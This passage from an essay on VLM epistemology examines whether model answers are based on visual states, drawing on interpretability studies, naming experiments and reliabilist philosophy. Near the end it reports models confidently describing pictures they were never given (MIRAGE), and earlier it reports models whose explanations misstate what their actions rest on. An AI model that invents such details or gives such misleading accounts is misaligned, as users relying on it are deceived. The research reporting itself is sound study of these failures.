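| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |

So a VLM can learn to base its answers on such tokens if they offer support that is hard to get from the picture. But the retrained model couldn't produce good tokens itself. With its own tokens, it solved 33% of the puzzles, about the same as a version trained on empty placeholders. The tokens it generated for different puzzles had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so they can hardly have represented the rotation in any particular puzzle.

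### A claim that no language model's output is properly based

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) makes the much more general claim that the outputs of large language models systematically lack proper basing relations. His evidence comes from two tasks in which a language model had to choose an action and explain why it should work.

In the first task, the model chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case study, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that a change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses (failed attempts to find data in fast memory). The program got up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed flat. In the second task, the model adjusted the training settings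 of a neural network, and 90% of its explanations were correct while 60% of its actions succeeded. In one case, it correctly diagnosed unstable training and chose a standard remedy, but the error increased. Chacón Sartori concludes that the actions don't result from the explanations in either task.

"Basing" here relates an explanation to an action, whereas it usually relates evidence to a belief. Even in his sense, the success rates don't establish the conclusion. A doctor who diagnoses an infection correctly and prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still based the prescription on the diagnosis. Someone may also act on a false theory and succeed by luck. Testing whether the action depended on the explanation would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the action changes, and neither task included such a test.

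Even when a model's explanation is false, its answer may also have a good basis that the explanation leaves out. Chacón Sartori describes a craftsman whose actions flow reliably from experience she can't put into words, and he counts those actions as based on that experience. He thinks language models are the opposite of such a craftsman, but a model that picks good compiler settings and explains them badly seems rather like her, although it does offer an explanation.

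These findings don't apply directly to VLMs, because the study used tasks without pictures and did not examine activations. A VLM that answers "blue" in one word also gives no explanation that could misstate the basis of its answer. But the study does give a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence of what an answer is based on, and this would apply to a VLM that goes on to describe how it recognised the colour.

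### Reasons as vectors that add

Patching shows whether a state makes a difference to the answer, and nothing in the method measures how strongly the state supports it. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a way to calculate this. They begin with a set of possible worlds, which for an image classifier can be pictures with their correct labels. A reason x is a vector with one number x(w) for each world w, and the number says how strongly the reason favours that world. Reasons combine by addition, like physical forces. If b(w) is the probability of world w beforehand, then after taking x into account the probability of a proposition A is

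new b(A) = Σ (w in A) e^x(w) · b(w) / Σ (all w) e^x(w) · b(w)

The strength of x for A compares the odds of A before and after:

strength = ½ · log(new odds of A / old odds of A)

Take just two worlds, one in which the banana in the picture is blue and one in which it is yellow. The new odds of blue are the old odds multiplied by e^(x(blue) − x(yellow)), so the strength works out as half of x(blue) − x(yellow). Now suppose the language prior gives blue a probability of 20%, and three neurons have the following made-up reasons vectors:

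| Reason | (blue, yellow) | Strength for "blue" | Probability of blue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 40% |
| Neuron 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 65% |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 8% |
| All three | (3.5, 1.5) | 1 | 65% |

Neurons 1 and 3 cancel, leaving the effect of neuron 2. A neuron with the vector (5, 5) would have a strength of zero, however active it was, because it doesn't favour either world. With more than two worlds, the strengths for a proposition don't always add up this way, although the vectors still do.

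Hornischer and Leitgeb get the reasons vector of a real neuron by recording its activation in each world. They did this for LeNet, a classic network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 images. Then, for images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network stopped recognising the digit in every case except for some images of the digit 1. Making it output a chosen digit was harder, as they had expected, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

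Unlike patching, the proposal accounts for the same state supporting several claims to different degrees. But the strengths depend on the choice of worlds. If every picture of something blue in the set has a watermark, a neuron that responds to the watermark will count as a strong reason for "blue". The calculation also uses only the neuron's own activations and ignores what later layers do with them, so a neuron could have a high strength for "blue" and no effect on the answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore define something closer to having a reason than to basing an answer on it, and their interventions are needed to test whether the answer is based on that reason. A similar test in a VLM would calculate which neurons at the image tokens most strongly support "blue", reverse them, and check whether the answer changes more than it does after an equally large change to neurons that have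 no bearing on colour.

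## Whether visual content must be named before it can support an answer

In the examples so far, the visual detail that mattered usually had an ordinary word, such as "blue" or "left". Much of what a picture shows has no ordinary word, such as the exact shape of a scribble or a place on a bicycle frame that only a mechanic could name. A VLM's answer might depend on such detail directly, or only on detail that the model has first classed under a word. If the second is true, no answer is based on a visual state whose content lacks a word, even if Evans was right that perception has content that doesn't need concepts.

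The model's answer always contains words. If a user shows the model a scribble and asks which of four others, labelled A to D, has the same shape, the model will output a letter. The woman with the paint chips also used words when she judged that the left chip matched the wall, though she had no word for the shade. The question is whether the model needs a word for the shape to choose the right letter.

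### Tasks that the visual states solve and the answers fail

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six tasks that need no special knowledge. The VLMs joined four different encoders to the language model Vicuna, with only the projector trained. In one of these tasks, low-level matching, the model gets two photographs of the same scene, taken from different angles or in different light. A dot marks a point in the first, and the model must choose which of four lettered dots in the second marks the same point.

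Fu and colleagues then solved the matching tasks without the language model. They took the encoder's vectors at the dots and chose the option whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the vector at the reference dot. The other tasks needed slightly different readouts, and only the one for depth involved any training. They also gave each VLM a blank picture to see what it would answer from the text alone. With the encoder DINOv2, the accuracies were:

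| Task | Options | Readout from encoder | VLM's answer | VLM with blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 4 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer | 2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same part of another object | 4 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same use | 4 | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Same art style | 2 | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd object out | 3 or 4 | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

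The VLMs chose each letter about as often with the picture as without it, so much of their behaviour seems to have been a fixed preference for certain letters. The readouts still worked at the image tokens through most of the language model, so the information was still there. Fu and colleagues separately trained the encoder, the projector and the language model on 5,000 examples of a task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model usually helped most, and they conclude that it is the bottleneck.

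The drop is perhaps unsurprising for a language model that was never trained on pictures, but they found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model. Their claim that the information is easily accessible fits some tasks better than others. With the SigLIP encoder, the readout for parts with the same use was right 24.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

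Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, looked further along, at the value vectors that the language model computes for its image tokens. These are the vectors V in the attention formula, which later positions average when they take in information from the picture. The three models were LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues checked whether the value vectors and the model's answer were right about the same example (apparently in LLaVA-OneVision, which they use for most of the paper):

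| | Matching points | Art style | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer right | 36.0% | 53.8% | 79.3% |
| Only the value vectors right | 7.5% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| Only the answer right | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.7% |

For art style, the value vectors gave the right answer in 72% of the cases the model got wrong (33.3 out of 46.2). For matching points, they did so in only 12% (7.5 out of 64), perhaps partly because the readout seems to have searched the whole second picture, which is harder than choosing among four options. Even so, the art-style result is much better evidence of unused information than the point-matching result.

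Neither study explains why the models leave the information unused.

### Points, shapes and faces with and without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that VLMs compare things by turning each into a word and comparing the words. This works for things with clear names, such as a star and a circle. When nothing has a clear name, the model uses vague or invented descriptions instead and makes mistakes.

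Shahgir and colleagues tested this with three four-option matching tasks, so guessing gives 25%. The first used pairs of photographs with marked points on objects. The researchers sorted the points by hand into those with well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and those without, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. This gave over 11,000 questions of each sort. The second task used either ten common shapes or "squiggles", curves that a program draws through random points. The third used faces, either of celebrities the model could recognise or of people who don't exist. An image generator produced four pictures of each person in different poses and lighting.

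In the direct condition, the model had to continue the sentence "The correct answer is". In the step-by-step condition, the prompt asked it to reason before choosing. For comparison, Shahgir and colleagues also read the answer from the image tokens. They took the tokens in a 30-by-30-pixel square at each labelled place and computed

score(REF, X) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(rᵢ, xⱼ)

where the rᵢ are the tokens at the reference and the xⱼ those at option X. Each reference token thus counts its best match in the option, and the option with the highest total wins. They call this representation probing, but unlike a linear probe it involves no training. They did it at every layer of the language model and reported the best one. Here are the accuracies for some of the models, in per cent:

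| Task and model | Named: direct | Named: in steps | Named: readout | Unnamed: direct | Unnamed: in steps | Unnamed: readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, Qwen3VL-2B | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 |
| Points, Qwen3VL-8B | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Points, InternVL3.5-14B | 31.9 | 43.4 | 56.4 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Shapes, Qwen3VL-2B | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
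| Shapes, Qwen3VL-8B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Shapes, Gemma3-12B | 72.7 | 91.8 | 98.5 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 89.3 |
| Faces, Qwen3VL-2B | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 |
| Faces, Qwen3VL-8B | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Faces, Gemma3-12B | 50.4 | 48.6 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 34.2 | 42.1 |

Every model did better on things with names. Step-by-step reasoning also helped more with named points than with unnamed ones, and the written steps suggest that this is because models match points by describing them in words. When asked about a point on an aircraft, Qwen3VL-2B described it as the nose cone, gave option C the same description, and chose C. When asked about an unnamed point on a car, it described both B and D as the top of the rear window and chose B, which was at the bottom.

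Reasoning in words lowered Qwen3VL-8B's score on squiggles by 19.4 points, from 57.1% to 37.7%. But it also lowered Qwen3VL-2B's score by 17.9 points on the faces of celebrities it could recognise. The naming explanation doesn't predict this second drop, because those faces have names.

The 57.1% is more than twice what guessing would give, and the squiggles have no established names. The direct answer plausibly depends partly on details of the shape that the model's descriptions leave out. If the model were only silently classing the squiggles under rough descriptions ("spiky", "two loops") and comparing those, it's hard to see why writing descriptions down should make it so much worse. This result is the best evidence in the paper that unnamed detail can affect an answer even without special training.

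Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review experiments with a similar result in people, who found a face harder to recognise after describing it in words. They also discuss Russian speakers, who have separate words for light and dark blue and tell the two apart faster, but lose this advantage if they have to do a verbal task at the same time. So words can speed up a discrimination that people can also make without them. The parallel with VLMs isn't exact, because a model's written description comes after the picture and can't change the image tokens. When the model picks a letter, the detail of the squiggle is still available, along with the bad description.

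### What a successful readout is evidence of

The researchers gave the readout the location of each shape, whereas Qwen3VL-2B had to find the labels in the picture, read them and work out which shape each belonged to. The readout result therefore doesn't quite show that the model has the evidence it needs for 74.2% of the squiggles and ignores most of it. Location matters a good deal because information about an object is largely in its own patches. When Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) removed the tokens for an object in LLaVA, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, accuracy at identifying it fell by over 70%.

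The readout also did the comparing. Two groups of image tokens can be similar even if the model has no state that represents the two shapes as the same. Similarly, a police station may have two matching fingerprints in separate folders, which is all the evidence needed to establish the match, but if no officer has compared them, no officer yet has a reason to believe they match.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores is a smaller problem. The first task has over 11,000 questions of each sort, so luck can't have raised those scores much. But the choice relies on the correct answers, which the model doesn't have, and the layers that produce the letter may not be able to use the information in the chosen layer.

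Some of the failures probably come from the model not finding the right place. After Fu and colleagues trained the language model, it attended more to the labelled points. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026), masking that highlighted the relevant region raised accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training. But trouble finding labels can't explain the effect of names, because the labels are the same whether the shapes are stars or squiggles, and Qwen3VL-8B chose correctly among the common shapes 99.7% of the time.

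Another explanation is that unnamed things are harder to tell apart. A star and a circle differ much more than two squiggles do, and the readout also did worse on unnamed things in every model. This may explain most of the gap for faces. Qwen3VL-8B's direct accuracy was 18.2 points lower for unknown people than for celebrities, and the readout's was 18.7 points lower. The image generator may also have kept celebrities' faces more consistent across pictures because it was trained on more photographs of them. Difficulty explains much less of the gap for shapes. In Gemma3-12B, the readout was only 9.2 points less accurate for unnamed shapes than for named ones, while the better of the two kinds of answer was 48.9 points less accurate.

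### Looking for the names with a logit lens

Shahgir and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for the words inside the models. At an image token on a star, it gave words like "and" and "in" for about the first 30 layers of Gemma3-12B. It then gave "triangle" and "pointed", "star" around layer 34, and later "five". For a photograph of the singer Jungkook, it gave his name and then "BTS", his group.

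To compare whole sets of pictures, they collected the top word at each image token of two shapes and measured how little the two sets of words, A and B, overlap:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In a made-up example, one shape gives the words "star", "pointed" and "red", and another gives "circle", "round" and "red". They share one of five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.8. Two squiggles that give "line", "shape", "red" and "line", "shape", "blue" share two of four distinct words, so their distance is 0.5. In Gemma3-12B and Qwen3VL-8B, the average distance was greater for known shapes and faces than for unknown ones from layer 4 onwards.

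This fits the proposed explanation, but the difference begins too early. At layer 4 of Gemma3-12B, the words from the logit lens still have nothing to do with the picture, so a greater distance there can't mean that the model has found better names. It may mean only that the activations for a star and a circle differ more than those for two squiggles, which would also produce different top words. The late appearance of "star" is also weak evidence, because the logit lens missed many readable image tokens when Krojer and colleagues compared it with LatentLens. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reply that they only need to compare known things with unknown ones.

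### Teaching names, and training without them

A better test is to keep the shapes the same and change only whether they have names. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3VL-2B and Gemma3-4B to name squiggles, using questions such as "What is the name of this object?" They used only single pictures with at most two shapes, so that the training wouldn't directly teach the models to match shapes across pictures. Some models learned ordinary nouns like "cup", some learned human names like "John", and some learned random strings of six characters. Their direct accuracy on the matching task then became:

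| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

After learning names for the shapes, the models wrote statements such as "REF is a brick and Choice D is a brick" when they reasoned in steps. This is good evidence that a model can match shapes by matching their names. In Qwen3VL-2B, the name sets that gave the highest accuracy also gave the greatest distances on the logit-lens measure. Gemma3-4B, however, did best with random strings. Shahgir and colleagues can only suggest that the length of the names affects how easily each model learns them.

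Learning names also requires learning to tell the shapes apart, and this alone might improve matching. One could separate the two effects by teaching a model the same name for two different squiggles. If the model matches by name, it should start to confuse the two squiggles, even if it could tell them apart before.

Words that come before a picture can also directly affect the model's visual state. When Liu and colleagues put the object's name before the pictures in their point-matching task, the score of LLaVA-OneVision's best value vectors rose from 46.1 to 46.5. Using a different object's name lowered it to 44.9. These small effects suggest that the vectors contained most of the detail needed to match points even without the word.

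In the last experiment in *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir and colleagues trained the same two models directly on matching, without names, using 1,000 image pairs of medium-complexity squiggles. On new squiggles of the same complexity, both models rose from about 30% to 98.7%. They also improved on mazes, which look nothing like squiggles and were not used in the training. On mazes with a grid size of 5, Qwen3VL-2B went from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma3-4B from 31.9% to 99.3%. On the most complex squiggles, however, both models reached only a little over 60%. The training also helped somewhat with faces and with points on objects, where Qwen3VL-2B gained 16 and 10.7 percentage points respectively.

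The directly trained Qwen3VL-2B scored higher than the version that had learned ordinary nouns (98.7% against 86.0%), even though the logit lens gave less distinct words for its shapes. A model has no learned labels for shapes it has never seen, so it can't use such labels to match them. It might still compose a description of each new shape, but that description would have to be far more exact than any the untrained models wrote.

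These results count strongly against the claim that a VLM can use only what it can name. The title *VLMs Need Words* is true, at most, of VLMs as they are currently trained. Shahgir and colleagues accept this when they call naming sufficient but not necessary and describe the failures as a learned shortcut. *DepthLM* (2026) reports a similar result for exact distances, which have no names of their own, though a model can state them as numbers. VLMs usually estimate poorly how far away things are in a picture, but training on text answers, with only sparse labels, brought a standard VLM to the accuracy of specialised vision models without changing its architecture.

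### Names and concepts

None of this shows that concepts are unnecessary, because a name is not a concept. The model that learned to output a random string for a squiggle has a name for it, but may be unable to do anything else with that name. Someone with a concept of the squiggle can use it in many judgements, such as that the squiggle is more jagged than another or would fit inside it. Conversely, a model could treat all squiggles of a certain kind alike across many tasks without having a word for the kind. The logit lens wouldn't reveal such a concept, since it only ranks vocabulary entries. The points that Shahgir and colleagues count as unnamed are also easy to think about. One can be described as "the junction between the handlebars and the stem", and most cyclists have all the concepts in that description.

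McDowell required only a capacity like the one we use in thinking "that shade", not a word for every shade, so a conceptualist can welcome both training results. Teaching the model names gave it a way to recognise a squiggle again, and its accuracy rose. Direct training arguably gave it a general ability to judge that two things have the same shape, which looks like applying the concept of same shape to "this one" and "that one". On this reading, the model did poorly before training because its visual states carried information but weren't yet available for judgement, as a conceptualist would expect.

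A nonconceptualist can reply that training didn't create the detail, since the readout detected it in the untrained models, and that the new ability depends on it. If a model can judge that two squiggles match only because its visual states already distinguish their shapes, those states come before the judgment in the order of explanation, as Heck argued about "that shade". Qwen3VL-8B's 57.1% also suggests that such detail affects answers before the model is trained to compare squiggles.

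The nonconceptualist seems to be right about where the detail comes from, but that doesn't settle whether the detail is a reason for the letter. McDowell could accept that detail outside the model's concepts influences the letter and still insist that this detail is only a cause. Accuracy figures can't settle the disagreement, because both views are compatible with the same states producing the same letters.

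### Facts about a thing that the model sees but isn't told the name of

Unlike matching squiggles, many questions require knowledge beyond the picture, and for these a name matters in a different way. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, asked models the same factual questions with the subject either named or shown. In the named version, the model got a question such as "In what year was Stonehenge legally protected?" with a meaningless picture, for example random pixels. In the shown version, it got a photograph of Stonehenge and a question about "the landmark in the image". A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA correctly answered 1882 when Stonehenge was named, but answered 1970 when it was shown.

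One study tested seven VLMs from the LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4o families on landmarks, dishes, everyday objects and handwritten digits. For each model, the study kept a question only if the model could identify the pictured object and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the object's name. It excluded questions the model could answer without knowing what the object was. On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time when the text named the object and 42.05% when they had only the picture. For digits, where the questions were sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", the figures were 98.66% and 31.28%.

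The selection somewhat favours the named version, because it kept only questions the model had already answered correctly in that wording, but this is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. The models could output "Stonehenge" when asked what the picture showed, so having a name available isn't enough. The computation that recalls the fact also has to use the name, or whatever state would produce it.

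Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, describe recalling facts about a pictured entity as a two-step problem: the model must first form a representation of the entity from the picture, then recall facts about it. A typed name makes the first step much easier. Ashok and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Its correct answers began to gain probability earlier in the network than its wrong ones. When it failed, its activations were also less like those in a run with both the picture and the name. Linear probes could flag these failures with over 92% accuracy.

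Writing the name first should help here, since the model had already shown that it could do each step separately. The opposite happened to Qwen3VL-8B with squiggles. The difference makes sense because the model learned its facts about Stonehenge mostly from text, where they appear with the name, whereas everything it needs to match a squiggle is in the picture.

### Distinctions for which people have no concept

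A squiggle lacks a name, but people can see it, draw it and think "that shape". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the stronger possibility that models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. The distinctions that a model represents and uses but people cannot interpret include what they call xeno-representations. They mainly discuss language models, but suggest that multimodal systems may be more likely to have such states, because a single direction in the activations could link features of pictures, music and text that no person would group together.

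They also argue formally that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. A property of a model's internal states can be treated as the set of states that have it. Three states, for example, give 2³ = 8 such sets. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many sets but only countably many descriptions that anyone can write in a finite alphabet, so some properties have no description.

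Pierucci and colleagues say clearly that most of these properties are arbitrary and that a model needn't use any of them. But the gap between their argument and their hypothesis is wider than this suggests, because a real network can't use a property that is beyond all description. Any distinction it computes has a finite description, namely its weights and the rule for reading off the result. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that for real networks the issue becomes how long the description is, and the infinite case then adds little. Only experiments can show whether a model uses some distinctions that have no description short and familiar enough for people to understand.

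Their point about method is more useful. Researchers usually choose a human concept and then look for it in the model, so it's not surprising that they mostly find human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model instead. A candidate would be a state that researchers can find again in many contexts, that changes the model's behaviour in specific ways when they alter it, and for which every description is weak or unstable. They sketch how to look for such a state, and remark that having a word for something and having a representation of it are separate properties.

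Suppose researchers found an internal state in a VLM that seemed to match no human concept, and altering it changed whether the model answered that a banana would soon rot. The lack of a human concept wouldn't by itself prevent the state from being the model's reason for its answer. On McDowell's view, it would matter whether the model had the concept, not whether people did. But the researchers would still have to show that the state represents something about the banana, and a stable effect on the answer isn't enough to show that. If they found that the state occurs whenever a banana is about to rot and not otherwise, they could describe well what it indicates, so it would no longer be a clear case of something beyond human concepts. If they found nothing that it indicates, they would have little reason to call it a representation of the banana.

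## Whether the route from image to answer is reliable

Two people in a car believe the fuel tank is half full. The driver believes it because she has just read the gauge, and her passenger believes it because he wants to get home without stopping. Reliabilists think only the driver's belief is justified, because reading gauges mostly leads to true beliefs and wishful thinking doesn't. Their theory is fairly easy to apply to VLMs, since researchers can count a model's correct answers without first deciding whether it has concepts or experiences. But researchers still have to decide which answers to count together, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

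### Justification from a good process

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that earlier theories of justification failed because they ignored what causes a belief. In one example, a bogus logician has taught Humperdink that any statement joining at least 40 claims with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement and believes it because of this rule. The seventh claim happens to be "I exist", so nobody could believe the statement falsely, since a believer has to exist. But Humperdink hasn't noticed this, so his belief isn't justified.

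The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives Goldman's proposal as two principles. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. If the process starts from other beliefs, those beliefs must be justified, and the process must produce mostly true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true. Goldman leaves the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a stronger version, in which a belief is justified only if a reliable process formed it.

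Goldman doesn't assume that people with justified beliefs can state their justification, or even that they have anything we could call one. Jack Lyons (2009) argued that a perceptual belief doesn't need a conscious experience to justify it either. On his view, the belief must come from a "primal system", which develops through learning together with innate constraints and doesn't reach its results by reasoning that introspection could reveal. If Lyons is right, a VLM's lack of consciousness wouldn't matter, though it would be a problem on Alston's or Martinis's account. A model that answers "blue" in one word arguably has something like a primal system, if its architecture can count as the innate constraints. A model that writes out its reasoning first fits the description less well.

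### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City, without giving him anything like a perception of it. BonJour thinks Norman's belief isn't justified, even though a reliable process produced it. A VLM that usually gets colours right but has no information about its own record would be in a similar position.

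Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list its process resembles. We judge Norman harshly because clairvoyance resembles other supposed psychic powers, which are on the unreliable list. His account explains our reaction to Norman but doesn't show whether it is correct. People would probably disagree about a VLM, depending on whether it reminded them of an eye or of a chatbot that makes things up.

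Lyons accepts that reliability isn't enough. He thinks we imagine that Norman gained his power recently and by accident, perhaps from radioactive waste, so we don't think of it as a primal system. A VLM's visual abilities come from long training, so his reply would favour the VLM over Norman. *Knowledge and Reliability*, which concerns knowledge rather than justification, argues instead that such stories are ambiguous and that neither reading refutes Goldman.

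### Which process to measure

We can describe any process in many ways. For example, we can describe what the driver did as using her eyes, reading a gauge, or reading this particular gauge in poor light. Each description picks out a type of process, and these types can differ widely in how often they lead to true beliefs. Reliabilists therefore have to say which type determines whether her belief is justified, which is known as the generality problem.

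A small experiment in *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much can depend on how a question is asked. The author showed LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, 39 pictures without a lamp and asked whether each contained one. (The absent object probably wasn't always a lamp, since the post mentions "word pairs".) The model answered "yes" every time, as it also did when asked about an object that was in the picture. The author then asked it to choose between two objects, for example with "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" It was right for 38 of the 39 pictures with the options in one order and 37 with them in the other. Two of the three misses were minor, since the model answered "Dalmatian" for a dog.

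| Description of the process | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "Is it there?" when it is | 39 of 39 | 100% |
| Answering "Is it there?" when it isn't | 0 of 39 | 0% |
| Answering "Is it there?" | 39 of 78 | 50% |
| Choosing between two named objects | 75 of 78 | 96% |
| Answering any of these questions | 114 of 156 | 73% |

Even the 50% depends on the author's having tested equal numbers of present and absent objects. If the object is there in a share p of the pictures, a model that always answers "yes" has a reliability of

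p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

People may well ask about lamps mostly when there is one. If p is 0.95, always answering "yes" is very reliable, so the answer seems justified under Goldman's first principle. Yet the model is just as likely to answer "yes" without a lamp as with one. The answer would therefore fail Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, which requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. But Nozick proposed this as a condition on knowledge, not on justification.

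Philosophers have suggested several ways to choose the type. James Beebe (2004) proposes, roughly, taking the broadest class of runs of the same procedure that we can't divide into parts with different success rates. But we can divide the "yes" answers into those about present objects, which are all true, and those about absent ones, which are all false. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson have argued that this problem is general, and that Beebe's method either picks out no definite class or makes "reliable" mean no more than "true".

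Juan Comesaña (2006) suggested identifying the process partly by the evidence the belief is based on. This seems to work better here. If "yes" is based on the wording of the question and "dog" on the image tokens, the two answers come from different types of process, and only the second type is good. We would then need to know what an answer is based on before measuring its reliability. The post provides some evidence of what descriptions are based on. When the author swapped the directions for "dog" and "cat" at the prompt and image tokens, a description of a Dalmatian on grass became one of a cat with black and white spots. But the post doesn't report the same swap for the yes/no questions.

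This was a small study of an old model, using 13 kinds of object, and larger studies suggest that VLMs don't typically answer "yes" to everything. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, a test designed to elicit false reports of absent objects. The model got 87.4% right, whereas always answering "yes" would give about 50%. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of pairs, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5. So the form of the question sometimes determines the answer, and this seems to happen more in small models.

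### What the lens found at the image tokens

The author of the lamp experiment also examined whether LLaVA's image tokens distinguish present objects from absent ones, using the Jacobian lens, a method from the AI company Anthropic. The lens measures how small changes in an activation affect later vectors, and averages these effects over many inputs to get one matrix J for each layer. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of a word t is

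score(t) = W[t] · (J h)

where h and W[t] are the same as in the logit lens. If J leaves h unchanged, the two lenses agree. The averaging means that the lens only detects content that a layer passes on in a fairly consistent way. Suppose that raising one entry of h adds 3 to the score of "lamp" in half of all contexts and subtracts 3 in the rest. The average effect is zero, so the lens gives that entry no weight for "lamp".

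The author used these scores to rank the 32,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, compared with 111 for absent objects named in the question and 430 for absent objects that the question didn't name. The logit lens showed the same pattern, with ranks of about 11, 282 and 3,142, so the result doesn't depend on the newer method.

The author slightly overstates the case in saying that the model's internal state seems to register that the object is absent. Rank 111 is still within the top half of one per cent of the vocabulary, and a weak signal for "lamp" isn't a representation that there is no lamp. To answer the yes/no question from this signal, the model would need a cut-off between weak and strong, but to choose between a lamp and a dog, it only needs to compare two signals. Because the lamp-or-dog question names both objects, any boost from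 being named should largely cancel out. This may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question, in addition to the bias towards "yes" that the author suggests.

### When the question affects what the model sees

When the question named an object that was not in the picture, that object moved from rank 430 to rank 111. The question came before the picture in these tests, so attention could carry a word such as "lamp" from the question to the image tokens. The state that should support the answer therefore seems to contain a trace of the question.

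Susanna Siegel argues that expectation can weaken the support an experience gives a belief. In her best-known example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry. This belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, which she takes as further evidence that he is angry. Siegel thinks Jill's experience gives her belief less support than an angry look normally would, because otherwise an unfounded belief could strengthen itself. Similarly, suppose a user asks whether an image contains a lamp, and the model answers "yes" because its image tokens favour "lamp". If they favour it partly because the user mentioned a lamp, the model is treating the question as visual evidence.

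The comparison may fail in several ways. A question isn't a belief, let alone an unjustified one. If people mostly ask about things that are there, a question about a lamp is weak evidence that the picture contains one, though the model shouldn't count this evidence twice. Jack's face actually looks different to Jill, whereas the word "lamp" may be present at the image tokens without changing how they represent anything in the picture. The lens can't be used to tell whether the word changes that representation or is merely present.

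It's also doubtful that the boost causes the "yes". The model's preference for "yes" over "no" developed almost identically from layer to layer for present and absent objects. If the difference between rank 16 and rank 111 barely affected this preference, the difference between 111 and 430 may not matter much either. A simple test would be to put the question after the picture, so that the image tokens can't contain any trace of it, and see whether the model still answers "yes".

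### Answers without a picture

A more drastic test removes the picture. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about pictures it never supplied, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. On average, the models described details of the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

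Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how much the models can answer without the pictures, because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without, so it kept 71%. Guessing would give 20%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 41.5 and 23.8, a ratio of 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

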